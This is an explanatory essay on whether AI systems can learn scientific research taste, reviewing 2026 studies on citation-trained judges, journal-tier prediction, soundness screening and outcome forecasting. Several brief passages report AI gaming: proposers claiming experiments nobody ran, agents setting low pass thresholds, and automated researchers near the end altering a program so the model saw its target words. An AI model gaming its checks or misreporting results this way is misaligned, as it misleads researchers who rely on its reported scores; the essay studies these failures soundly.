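The agents matched researchers' choices more closely on what to study than on how to study it. In automated research, one model's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that people worked on, but only about half of the task-method combinations. The proposals almost never matched a paper's approach or research plan. Human papers also match one another much less often on approach than on problem, so part of this difference is expected.

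Like agreement with the researchers in TASTE, these scores measure imitation directly and quality only indirectly. A model that proposed a better method than anyone used in 2026 would get no credit. To check quality, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 for overall quality and the proposals 39. The gap was largest for expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50.

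The review also shows that a model can match more human ideas without producing better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but got the highest rating of the six models, 47, which was close to that of the papers. Individual proposals that matched a human idea did come closer to the papers on expected success, trailing by 15 points compared with 26 for the others, but the gap in overall rating was about the same for both groups.

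Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, and that the agents lack research taste. The ratings give this some support. But reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so a dislike of machine-written text may have affected their scores. Nobody carried out the proposals. The papers also had an advantage because researchers had already dropped the projects that failed.

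The low matching scores are even harder to interpret. The people who wrote the 2026 papers had code from earlier projects, unpublished results, and colleagues who told them what didn't work. They could also read each other's papers as the year went on. The agents had only the older literature, like the imitator without the private hint, so even a model with excellent taste might propose different approaches. The agents had also not trained on records of researchers' decisions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well such training would work.

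### Recording decisions as they happen

If missing cues are a large part of the problem, better records could help. The Nintil essay proposes large libraries of examples that show experts dealing with real cases, along with the context. It suggests that these would let people acquire expertise faster without an apprenticeship, but calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Robotics researchers have tried recording more than the expert's actions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, even though the person was attending only to the cup. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses this kind of error by recording where people look during demonstrations and using that gaze data in training. Adding gaze data to an earlier method for avoiding irrelevant cues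 worked better than the earlier method alone.

The closest equivalent for a researcher would be a log of the plots, papers and messages she opened before making a decision. Before seeing the result, she could also briefly note the options she was considering and what she expected from each. Dunbar's recordings of laboratory meetings captured some of this, because the scientists discussed alternatives aloud before choosing. Collins's proposal that papers report how many runs it took to get a first success would also help, but readers would learn only how much persistence was needed, not what the researcher tried along the way.

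Such records would have drawbacks. A researcher who has to list her options may start to choose the one that is easiest to defend. Colleagues who know that someone is recording may stop giving hints. The researcher's stated reasons may also be wrong, so it is probably more important to record what she saw than why she thinks it mattered.

The most valuable decisions are also scarce. If each researcher chooses only ten major problems in a career, a thousand researchers would provide 10,000 choices. Because researchers have different habits and private information, an imitator that pooled their choices could easily learn an average that describes none of the researchers.

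## Learning from citations and journal decisions

Few researchers keep records of their decisions, but the scientific community produces huge numbers of judgments on research, such as citations and journal decisions. A machine can learn from these without anyone recording what happened in the laboratory.

Verdicts such as citations and journal decisions rank one piece of work above another, which imitation does not do. An imitator treats the microbiologist's fluid test and her eighth failed purification alike, as things she did. But verdicts record what people valued, and people can value a false claim. A learner that relied on the verdicts of Blondlot's French supporters would have ranked N-rays highly, while outcome feedback from Wood's prism test would have counted against N-rays.

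Citations and journal decisions also come late and apply to a whole paper. Suppose the microbiologist's paper on the enzyme gets 60 citations in five years. That number reflects her choice of question, the flask she kept, her controls and how clearly she wrote, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Training a judge on citation counts

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They started with 2.1 million preprints from before 2025 in physics, mathematics, computer science and a few other fields. They then paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, since older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if

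lead ≥ 8 citations, and lead ÷ higher count ≥ 0.3

A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 does not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge is a language model that reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and picks a paper. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 if it doesn't, and training compares it with the other seven:

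advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ their standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the final pick, so the model has to learn from the reward alone which features of an abstract correlate with citations.

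Tong and colleagues tested the judges on another 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32. A judge based on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, was right on 82.7% of them. Without the judge's training, Qwen3-30B got 69.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6%. With only 1,000 pairs, the judge's lead of about one point over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. The judge did better in physics and mathematics, while GPT-5.4 did better in computer science.

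The model judged each pair of papers twice, with the order swapped, and an answer counted only if it picked the right paper both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. One small model scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards, so it must have strongly favoured one position at first. Some of the 30B judge's 13-point gain may likewise come from greater consistency rather than better judgment.

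The models might also have memorized which papers became famous. Tong and colleagues checked this by testing the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its citation data ended. The judge scored 83.1%, against 71.7% for its base model. The base model came out in July 2025, so it could not have been trained on papers from that autumn. On the 194 pairs from September to December, the scores were 81.4% and 69.6%. The judge can therefore predict citations that were not in its training data. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when those papers were less than eleven months old, so the test measures early attention rather than the long-term impact in the definition.

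### Fame, topic and fashion

Researchers may cite a paper because its author is famous or its topic is popular. The judge isn't given authors' names, though an abstract can reveal a well-known group by mentioning its earlier systems. To control for these factors, Tong and colleagues assembled 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They made another 245 pairs of papers with very similar titles and abstracts. The two judges based on Qwen3 models still beat their base models by 8 to 12 points on these pairs.

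The gains therefore don't come mainly from recognising famous professors or broad topics. The controls are less effective against fashion. One of two papers on nearly the same subject may use a more fashionable method, and a judge that ignored this would predict citations less well. Two papers by the same professor can also have different coauthors, one much better known than the other.

The citation judge also picked the paper with higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These pairs were easy, because Tong and colleagues compared roughly the top tenth of submissions with the bottom tenth and removed many on which reviewers disagreed. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, the judge was right 70.6% of the time and its base model 65.0%, a difference of nine pairs, so it would give the microbiologist little help.

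Some of what the judge learned was specific to particular fields. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science papers, its score in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, whereas training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. This is roughly what one would expect if taste were partly general but depended more on what a research community currently cares about.

Citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, offers another measure. It is the slope *b* in a straight line fitted to a paper's record:

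citations after *t* months = *a* + *bt*

One small test used 38 papers from early 2024, all on reinforcement-learning methods for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' core ideas in pairs, and all three did badly at predicting which would gain citations fastest. Gemini did better with the full introductions and methods sections, which often contain hindsight. Its ranking then had a correlation of about 0.53 with the real one (1 would be perfect).

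The test used few papers and did not compare the models with people, and the models were not trained on citations. Even so, it suggests that citations are much harder to predict when the papers share a narrow topic and the model is given only the idea. Researchers often face that situation when they choose between two versions of a project.

### Teaching a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion weights, to train models that propose research. The proposer reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, which takes 28 comparisons, and each idea's reward is

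reward = comparisons won ÷ 7

An idea that beats five of the others gets 0.71. Training then favours the ideas that did better than the rest of their group. A tournament avoids having to give a single idea an absolute score, which is harder than judging which of two ideas is better.

Tong and colleagues evaluated the proposers by having three general models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. The larger proposer's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Against ideas from the three general models themselves, they won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training.

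Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. A proposer trained against a judge not trained on citation counts still won 73.0% of the time, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. Much of the remaining improvement may come from learning what language models in general prefer.

The voting models were also given the same question, identically worded, that the judge was given during training. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by noting that it was right on 84.4% of their pairs of real papers. But the proposer was trained to win comparisons between abstracts, and those papers were not written for that purpose. Nobody carried out the ideas, as with the proposals in TASTE, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

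Suppose the judge has learned, correctly, that papers about soil bacteria get more citations if the abstract mentions hospital infections. Authors usually mention them because they have found something that matters to medicine, but a proposer can mention them in any idea about soil bacteria without having found any such thing. The judge's scores for the proposer's ideas would then mean much less, even though the judge would still be as accurate as before on papers by people.

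Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, warn that a proposer can earn reward through polished wording, repackaged literature, or claims to have finished experiments that nobody ran. They trained proposers to suit individual researchers, using a separate judge for each, based on that researcher's ratings of 2,000 ideas. To keep the proposer from earning reward for style, another model rewrites each idea in neutral words before the judge sees it. A further model subtracts penalties for faults such as unsupported claims, lack of novelty and plans that are hard to carry out.

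These precautions seem sensible, but the evidence that they produce better ideas is weak. Two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own proposers with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older model, and preferred their proposers' ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and 17 of 30 pairs. Random choices would favor the proposers in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time.

Another result from Gu and colleagues casts doubt on letting language models vote on research ideas. Judges trained on the two researchers' ratings predicted their preferences in 77% and 80% of new pairs. Judges trained on ratings by three language models predicted those preferences in only 46% to 67% of pairs. Each researcher's preferences were much easier to predict from the other researcher's ratings (about 75%) than from a language model's. The language models had scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, not likely citations,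 so this doesn't directly refute the vote in Tong's study. It does show that language models can agree with each other but disagree with researchers.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, compared a language model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published and cited. An idea generator read only papers from before a cutoff date, and Jiang scored its ideas by the citations and venues of matching papers from the next 30 months. Ideas that the language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang takes this to mean that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the method also gives low scores to good ideas that nobody pursued, and the most original ideas are probably the least likely to have a match.

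### Predicting where a paper appeared

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as a training signal because they take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available when an editor decides whether to publish a paper. Gong and colleagues therefore trained models on "institutional traces", the record of which journals published which work.

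The study covered eight social sciences, and experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words and was instructed to leave out the results, the journal and the authors. The task was to name the journal's tier from the pitch alone. Each tier had the same number of pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

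For management research, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,479 pitches, each with a one-word label, and tested the models on 120 pitches from articles that appeared after June 2025. This was the only field in which they also tested people.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 general models, on average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of these | 38.8% |
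| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| The best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, so the editors' figure covers 89 of the 120 pitches. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

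The model and the journal editors had different tasks, so its lead of almost 18 points may not mean that it has better taste. The editors rated the quality of each idea, and Gong and colleagues marked them wrong whenever their rating differed from the journal's tier. An editor who correctly rated a dull idea low was marked wrong if a top journal had published it. The fine-tuned model was also trained on thousands of labelled examples. The editors had none, and only about three of them rated the average pitch.

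Much of the model's advantage came from placing the boundaries between tiers more accurately. The editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries in different places. The general models also placed the boundaries poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest. When the task was only to choose which of two pitches came from the higher tier, the general models were right 74% to 79% of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score on this task from 76.0% to 84.3%. That gain of about 8 points is a better estimate of what it learned about relative quality than the 28-point gap on the four-tier task.

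Even those 8 points may not all reflect quality, because a model could learn which topics each journal publishes. The lowest tier includes journals that don't really belong to their field. The sociology list, for example, contained some tourism journals, so a model might guess the tier of a pitch about hotels from its topic. Gong and colleagues ran checks without such journals. They also argue that if surface cues were enough, the general models would have done better, since their training data probably included information about journal rankings. That argument is unconvincing, because nobody had shown the general models which topics went with which tier in this test.

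Gong and colleagues claim that their method extracts what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, a standard that a field applies but no single reviewer can state. One result fits this claim. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, against 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on the older articles also used the top label about 50% too often, apparently because it had learned the field's standard from before it rose.

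They also found that a model trained to reason in words before answering reached only 40.3%, well below the models that gave only a label. They see this as a sign that the judgment is hard to put into words. But Tong's citation judge writes out its reasoning and still improved a great deal, so the difference may come from how the two groups trained their models. The learned standard was also fairly specific to one field. Management models averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

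### The failures that verdicts leave out

Both groups trained their models on projects that somebody had finished and written up. A citation count is some evidence of an answer's value, but not of the chance of getting it, because every project in the data produced an answer.

A judge that predicted citations perfectly would choose the microbiologist's soil community project. That project had by far the most valuable answer in her table, but it ranked last once she accounted for the risk and the years of work. When Tong's judge compares proposed ideas, it is instructed to assume that both papers are published, so the comparison leaves out the risk of failure.

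Abstracts are also written after the results are known. The microbiologist's abstract reports an enzyme that destroys an antibiotic, but when she chose the problem she could have written only that one strain survived and she didn't know why. A judge that learns from such abstracts partly learns to recognise interesting results, which is much easier than recognising questions that will lead to them.

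Gong and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing results from their pitches, but some hints remained. One sample pitch, about how employers view applicants who list video gaming on a résumé, includes the claim that the study highlights "actual hiring biases". Even when a pitch contains no hints, its authors framed the question after they knew the answer.

Work that no journal accepted is also missing. Even the articles in Gong and colleagues' lowest tier were accepted by a journal, though better journals may have rejected some of them first. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that journals may favour incremental work and established approaches, and that a model trained on journal decisions may inherit this preference. Such a model would be most likely to mislead a researcher whose idea was good but unfamiliar.

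### Whether models can spot a bad plan

Conference submissions partly remedy this, because they include work that reviewers thought was poor. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) selected 1,099 of 35,209 ICLR submissions on which confident reviewers largely agreed about soundness. A language model reduced each one to a proposal with a hypothesis and planned experiments but no results. Twelve general models then classified the proposals by whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. Soundness labels are closer than citation counts to measuring whether a claim will hold, though they are still reviewers' opinions.

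With ordinary instructions, the models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, approvals fell to 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4, the best model under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

The strict instructions mostly made the models harsher without making them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of their success rates at approving sound proposals and at rejecting unsound ones went from 59% to 58%, where random guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 63% to 69%.

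Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 200 are sound, and screens them with such a model before running any experiments. At the average rates, a model given ordinary instructions would pass 184 sound ideas and 592 unsound ones, raising the share of sound ideas only from 20% to 24%. With strict instructions, the share would rise to 31%, but the model would reject 128 of the 200 sound ideas.

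The ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have called a plan unsound because its results were poor. Ho and colleagues therefore asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study doesn't show how well people would do at the task.

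The models do detect gross errors. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one of them after Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments. It was much less sensitive to subtle flaws, which a researcher is most likely to miss in her own plan.

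## Learning from how projects turn out

A plan that reviewers call sound may still fail. Unlike the citations that Tong and colleagues used as a reward, a project's outcome can correct a mistake that a whole field shares. But it is hard to get enough outcomes to learn from.

Suppose a researcher repeatedly chooses between two projects and picks the better one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The number of independent outcomes it takes to tell her from a guesser is

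*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) ÷ (*p* − 0.5)]²

where *p* is her true success rate. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting real skill.

| How often she picks the better project | Outcomes needed | Years at three projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | 65 |
| 70% | 47 | 16 |
| 80% | 20 | 7 |

These figures are optimistic. They assume that she finds out each time whether the rejected project would have done better, but usually nobody carries that project out. Three projects a year is also a lot if each takes two years. And 194 outcomes would show only that she has some skill, not which of her habits is responsible.

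A researcher doesn't need statistical proof before she changes her mind, and she can learn more from a failed project than the fact that it failed. But she can't learn to choose problems from her own results alone, because they are a poor guide to how well she chooses. If a career includes ten major choices, someone who guesses with even odds has a 38% chance of getting at least six right, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a 37% chance of getting five or fewer.

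### Where the other evidence comes from

Small experiments give results much faster. If the microbiologist runs two tests like the one on the filtered fluid each week, she will have 194 results in under two years. The human experts in TasteVal ran more than 40 experiments in a single attempt.

She can also learn from her colleagues. If twenty researchers each do three projects a year and talk about their failures, she would hear about 194 outcomes in a little over three years. The outcomes would not be fully independent, since people in one department often use the same methods and may fail for the same reason.

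Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who mentors beginners, compares learning research taste to training a neural network, which performs poorly at first and improves with examples. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Feedback on an experiment may take hours or days, while feedback on a research idea can take months, so he expects people to learn to design experiments well before they learn to choose projects. He advises beginners to prefer projects that give clear results early.

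Nanda considers a mentor perhaps the best way to speed up this learning, because a mentor can say at once which of two experiments looks better. He suggests that students predict the mentor's answer and reasons before asking, then work out why any prediction was wrong. He also suggests that they repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Students learn much more from a conversation this way than by just taking the advice. Nanda recommends doing the same with papers, guessing the methods and results before reading on, but warns that published work is a biased sample.

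This is one mentor's experience, and nobody has tested it against other ways of teaching. The advice is sensible, but a mentor's correction is quick because it doesn't wait for the outcome. It is an opinion, and the mentor may have little evidence for it. Someone who has supervised 30 students through three projects each has seen 90 outcomes, less than half of 194. Nanda himself warns that researchers generally become confident long before their intuitions become accurate.

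### When to trust an expert's intuition

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a long disagreement about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its errors, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions without being able to explain them. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not good evidence that either condition holds.

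Another psychologist, Robin Hogarth, distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them himself.

Choosing the next experiment is the easiest of the four research skills to learn from results, because the microbiologist makes this choice often and usually gets a result within days. But if her cultures vary from week to week, she may mistake luck for good judgment.

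Judging anomalies is a less kind learning environment because she gets feedback only on those she pursues. In the invented notebooks she followed up 48 of 400 anomalous flasks, so she learned nothing about the other 352. She could make the environment kinder by testing 20 of the discarded flasks at random, which would take about a month. If 5% of the discarded flasks contained a real effect, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

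Feedback on dead ends is one-sided, because researchers seldom find out that they abandoned a method too early. A researcher who learned only from the months she regretted spending on hopeless methods would give up earlier and earlier.

Problem selection is the hardest research skill to learn from outcomes. Results are few and slow, and the signs of a good problem change as a field develops new methods. A famous researcher's choice of topic can also help to make that topic succeed, because money and good students follow her to it. Its success then seems to confirm her taste, although another topic might have done as well with the same support.

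### Testing decisions with hindsight

AI agents can attempt the same task many times, so their logs sometimes show what happened after each of two choices. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, used such logs to build Taste-Bench, a set of 502 questions about decision forks, where an agent could have gone in two directions and the logs show which one worked better. The model being tested reads the task, the log up to the fork and a short description of each direction, then chooses one.

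Some forks come from pairs of attempts at the same task, where one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The rest are detours, in which an agent tried one approach, ran into a failure and then succeeded with another. In one detour, an agent was looking for the formula behind a table of numbers. It had found that 1/X₄ explained nearly all of Y and that the remainder depended on X₃. It tried fitting a straight line to X₃, which failed, and then tried each permitted function until it found

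Y = 1/X₄ + cos(X₃)

The log in the question stops just before the agent tries the straight line.

Software engineering tasks supplied 390 of the forks, and AI research tasks supplied 112. Pan and colleagues began with 4,657 candidates, and the model that searched the logs rejected most of them. They then removed questions that four other models could all answer without reading the log, and questions where at least one of those models didn't agree with the recorded answer after seeing how the runs ended. Two people also reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. Once they knew the outcomes, they had a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgments and agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of those.

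As with the citation judge, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 2026, scored 59.7%. When Pan and colleagues counted each answer separately, it was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models did worse at forks where the evidence that settled which direction was better came later. GPT-5.5 labelled each fork by how much an observer would have to see before the better direction became clear.

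| What would justify the better direction | Questions | Average accuracy of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive fact already in the log | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints already in the log | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

The last figure is slightly below chance. It may reflect poor taste, or the log may have contained no clue to the better direction at some of these forks, so that even an excellent engineer would have had to guess. Scores from people who had not seen the outcomes would help separate these explanations.

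The recorded answers can also be wrong about which decision was better. Suppose one direction succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. If each is tried once, there is a 30% chance that only the better one succeeds (0.6 × 0.5) and a 20% chance that only the worse one does (0.5 × 0.4). So when only one succeeds, it is the worse one 40% of the time. Pan and colleagues tried to keep only forks where the decision clearly caused the result, but the model that made this judgment also had access to how the runs had ended.

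Longer reasoning did not help overall. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed the score by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both within the margin of error. On the research forks alone, Luna improved from 43.8% to 54.5%. This resembles Fable 5's gain on research proposals when it had more time, but Luna's gain amounts to only 12 questions.

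### Training with a teacher that knows the answer

Pan and colleagues then used the forks to train a model. The teacher and the student both start as the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The teacher gets the question and a note identifying the direction that succeeded, and generates its reasoning. The student gets only the question. At each word of the teacher's reasoning, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word closer to the teacher's. The student learns to produce reasoning that leads to the better direction without the note. In a short second stage, it generates its own reasoning and learns from the correct final answers.

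The teacher is no more skilled than the student but knows how things turned out. A supervisor does something similar when she takes a student back to a decision in a finished project and explains what he should have noticed. The weakness of both methods is that someone who knows the answer can find reasons for it that would have convinced nobody at the time.

Pan and colleagues trained only on the software engineering forks. They split these into halves with no tasks in common, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. The students also did better when Pan and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of the options into a single choice, so the gain was not just from becoming less sensitive to order. By this measure, the trained students were right on 287 of the 390 forks (74%) and the untrained model on 207 (53%).

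The students' choices also helped another agent with 41 software tasks that were not in the students' training data. The agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without advice, 33.7% with the students' advice, and 39.0% when the advice was correct at every fork. The students chose correctly at 77 of the 98 forks in these tasks.

Some of this improvement may not come from the students' judgment. The notes described decisions that had determined how earlier attempts at the same tasks turned out, and nobody has such a list for a new task. They also told the agent to run tests before submitting its work, which could help by itself. Giving another group of agents the same notes with randomly chosen directions would show how much the judgment added.

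Pan and colleagues neither trained nor tested the students on the 112 research forks. A software engineer can often run the tests within minutes and find out whether a change works. A model can learn from hindsight under those conditions, but the method may work less well when results take months or researchers disagree about what they mean.

### Predicting which idea will work

Published papers contain many outcomes that a model can learn from without anyone running another experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. A model read a description of each method, without the results, and had to predict which would win on more benchmarks. In one pair, both methods were ways to get around a language model's safety training.

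Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on 6,000 pairs. They tested it on 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one method published after June 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. A search program also gave it summaries of relevant older papers. Training raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%. As in Taste-Bench, an answer counted only if it stayed correct when the order changed, so some of the gain may reflect greater consistency.

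The system was right on 29 of 45 pairs from language research (64.4%). Five researchers with relevant experience, from a group of 25, judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). They spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. Wen and colleagues afterwards picked out the most accurate researcher for each topic, and those researchers together scored 60.0%. The comparison suggests that experts find the task hard, but it is too small to establish how far ahead the system is.

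Published pairs may also be easier than real decisions. Researchers tend to publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so a model could improve its accuracy by recognising which method the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and found that accuracy barely depended on which method was newer. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the system to choose them. They also tested 289 possible cues suggested by a language model. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so the system probably relied on some of these cues but not on any one alone.

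A better test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had already carried out 35 of them for another study, which gave 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It would also be useful to compare the system with a rule that always picks the existing method, since new ideas often fail.

Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 learned much better from the results alone than from its own written reasoning, which brought it to only 48%. They suspect the reasoning was unsound even when it happened to reach the right answer. Pan's teacher, by contrast, had the answer before it started to reason. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which kind of training is better.

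*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to smaller models, with 8 billion weights, and takes its pairs from public benchmark leaderboards. Leaderboards have many clear results, but they rarely include ideas that researchers abandoned after a week.

### Carrying out the ideas

The 33 comparisons came from a project that paid people to carry out research ideas whether or not they looked promising. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. They could change details such as the data, but not the central method.

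Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas as proposals. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |

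Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on both measures, and also on novelty and excitement. The human ideas finished ahead, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be. In the second round, they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked in the first.

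The researchers' changes explain little of the drop. For example, they replaced planned human ratings with automatic scoring in six of the AI ideas to save time and money, but the result was the same without those six.

Overall scores before and after the experiments were almost uncorrelated, at −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. These estimates are imprecise, and a correlation of 0.5 among the human ideas would still fit the data. But they are a reason to be cautious about every study in which experts or models rate proposals that nobody carries out. The size of the gap may be different in other fields or with newer systems, because the ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model.

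*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six much newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers on language research and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. The model ranked the five and estimated each one's chance of passing a threshold it had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so the study shows how rejected options turn out, which human researchers almost never see.

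Three language models judged the results. The agents' first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that ranking the experiments worked better than taking the one the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy that had read only the paper and the five plans. Two of the three judges were also among the models being tested, and the value of an experiment was still a matter of opinion after it had run.

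Whether an experiment succeeded depended partly on the threshold the agent had set. Four agents tested the hypothesis that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three agents had required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required eight and failed. An agent rewarded for passing its own tests would soon learn to set low thresholds.

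### The costs of training on outcomes

The 43 human projects took about 4,400 hours. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each person, they cost roughly $114,000, excluding computing and reviews. They produced less than a quarter of the 194 outcomes needed to recognise a researcher who is right 60% of the time.

Machines can run some experiments much faster. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model proposes changes to a training program, a second writes the code, and a cluster of GPUs runs it. The two tasks were to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning and to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

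They first let models see earlier results and propose new ideas for up to ten rounds, without changing the models' weights. Accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student scored in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

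They then used the results as a reward to train the model that proposed the ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that each batch of ideas used 256 GPUs in parallel on the mathematics task and 1,024 on the other. The average result improved but the best result did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

Training on average scores can reward this kind of caution. Suppose a simple idea always scores 0.50. An ambitious one scores 0.70 in 20% of attempts, 0.45 in 40%, and zero in the other 40% because the code crashes. The ambitious idea averages only 0.32, so training on the average favours the simple one. But researchers usually care more about their best result than their average one, and a laboratory that tried 20 such ambitious ideas and kept the best would reach 0.70 almost every time.

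A system can also raise its score without doing better research. During development, the automated researchers in the study by Si and colleagues several times made changes to the program that let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict. This raised the model's score without making it any better at predicting. Si and colleagues then kept the evaluation settings fixed and made the model predict one word at a time in the final test.

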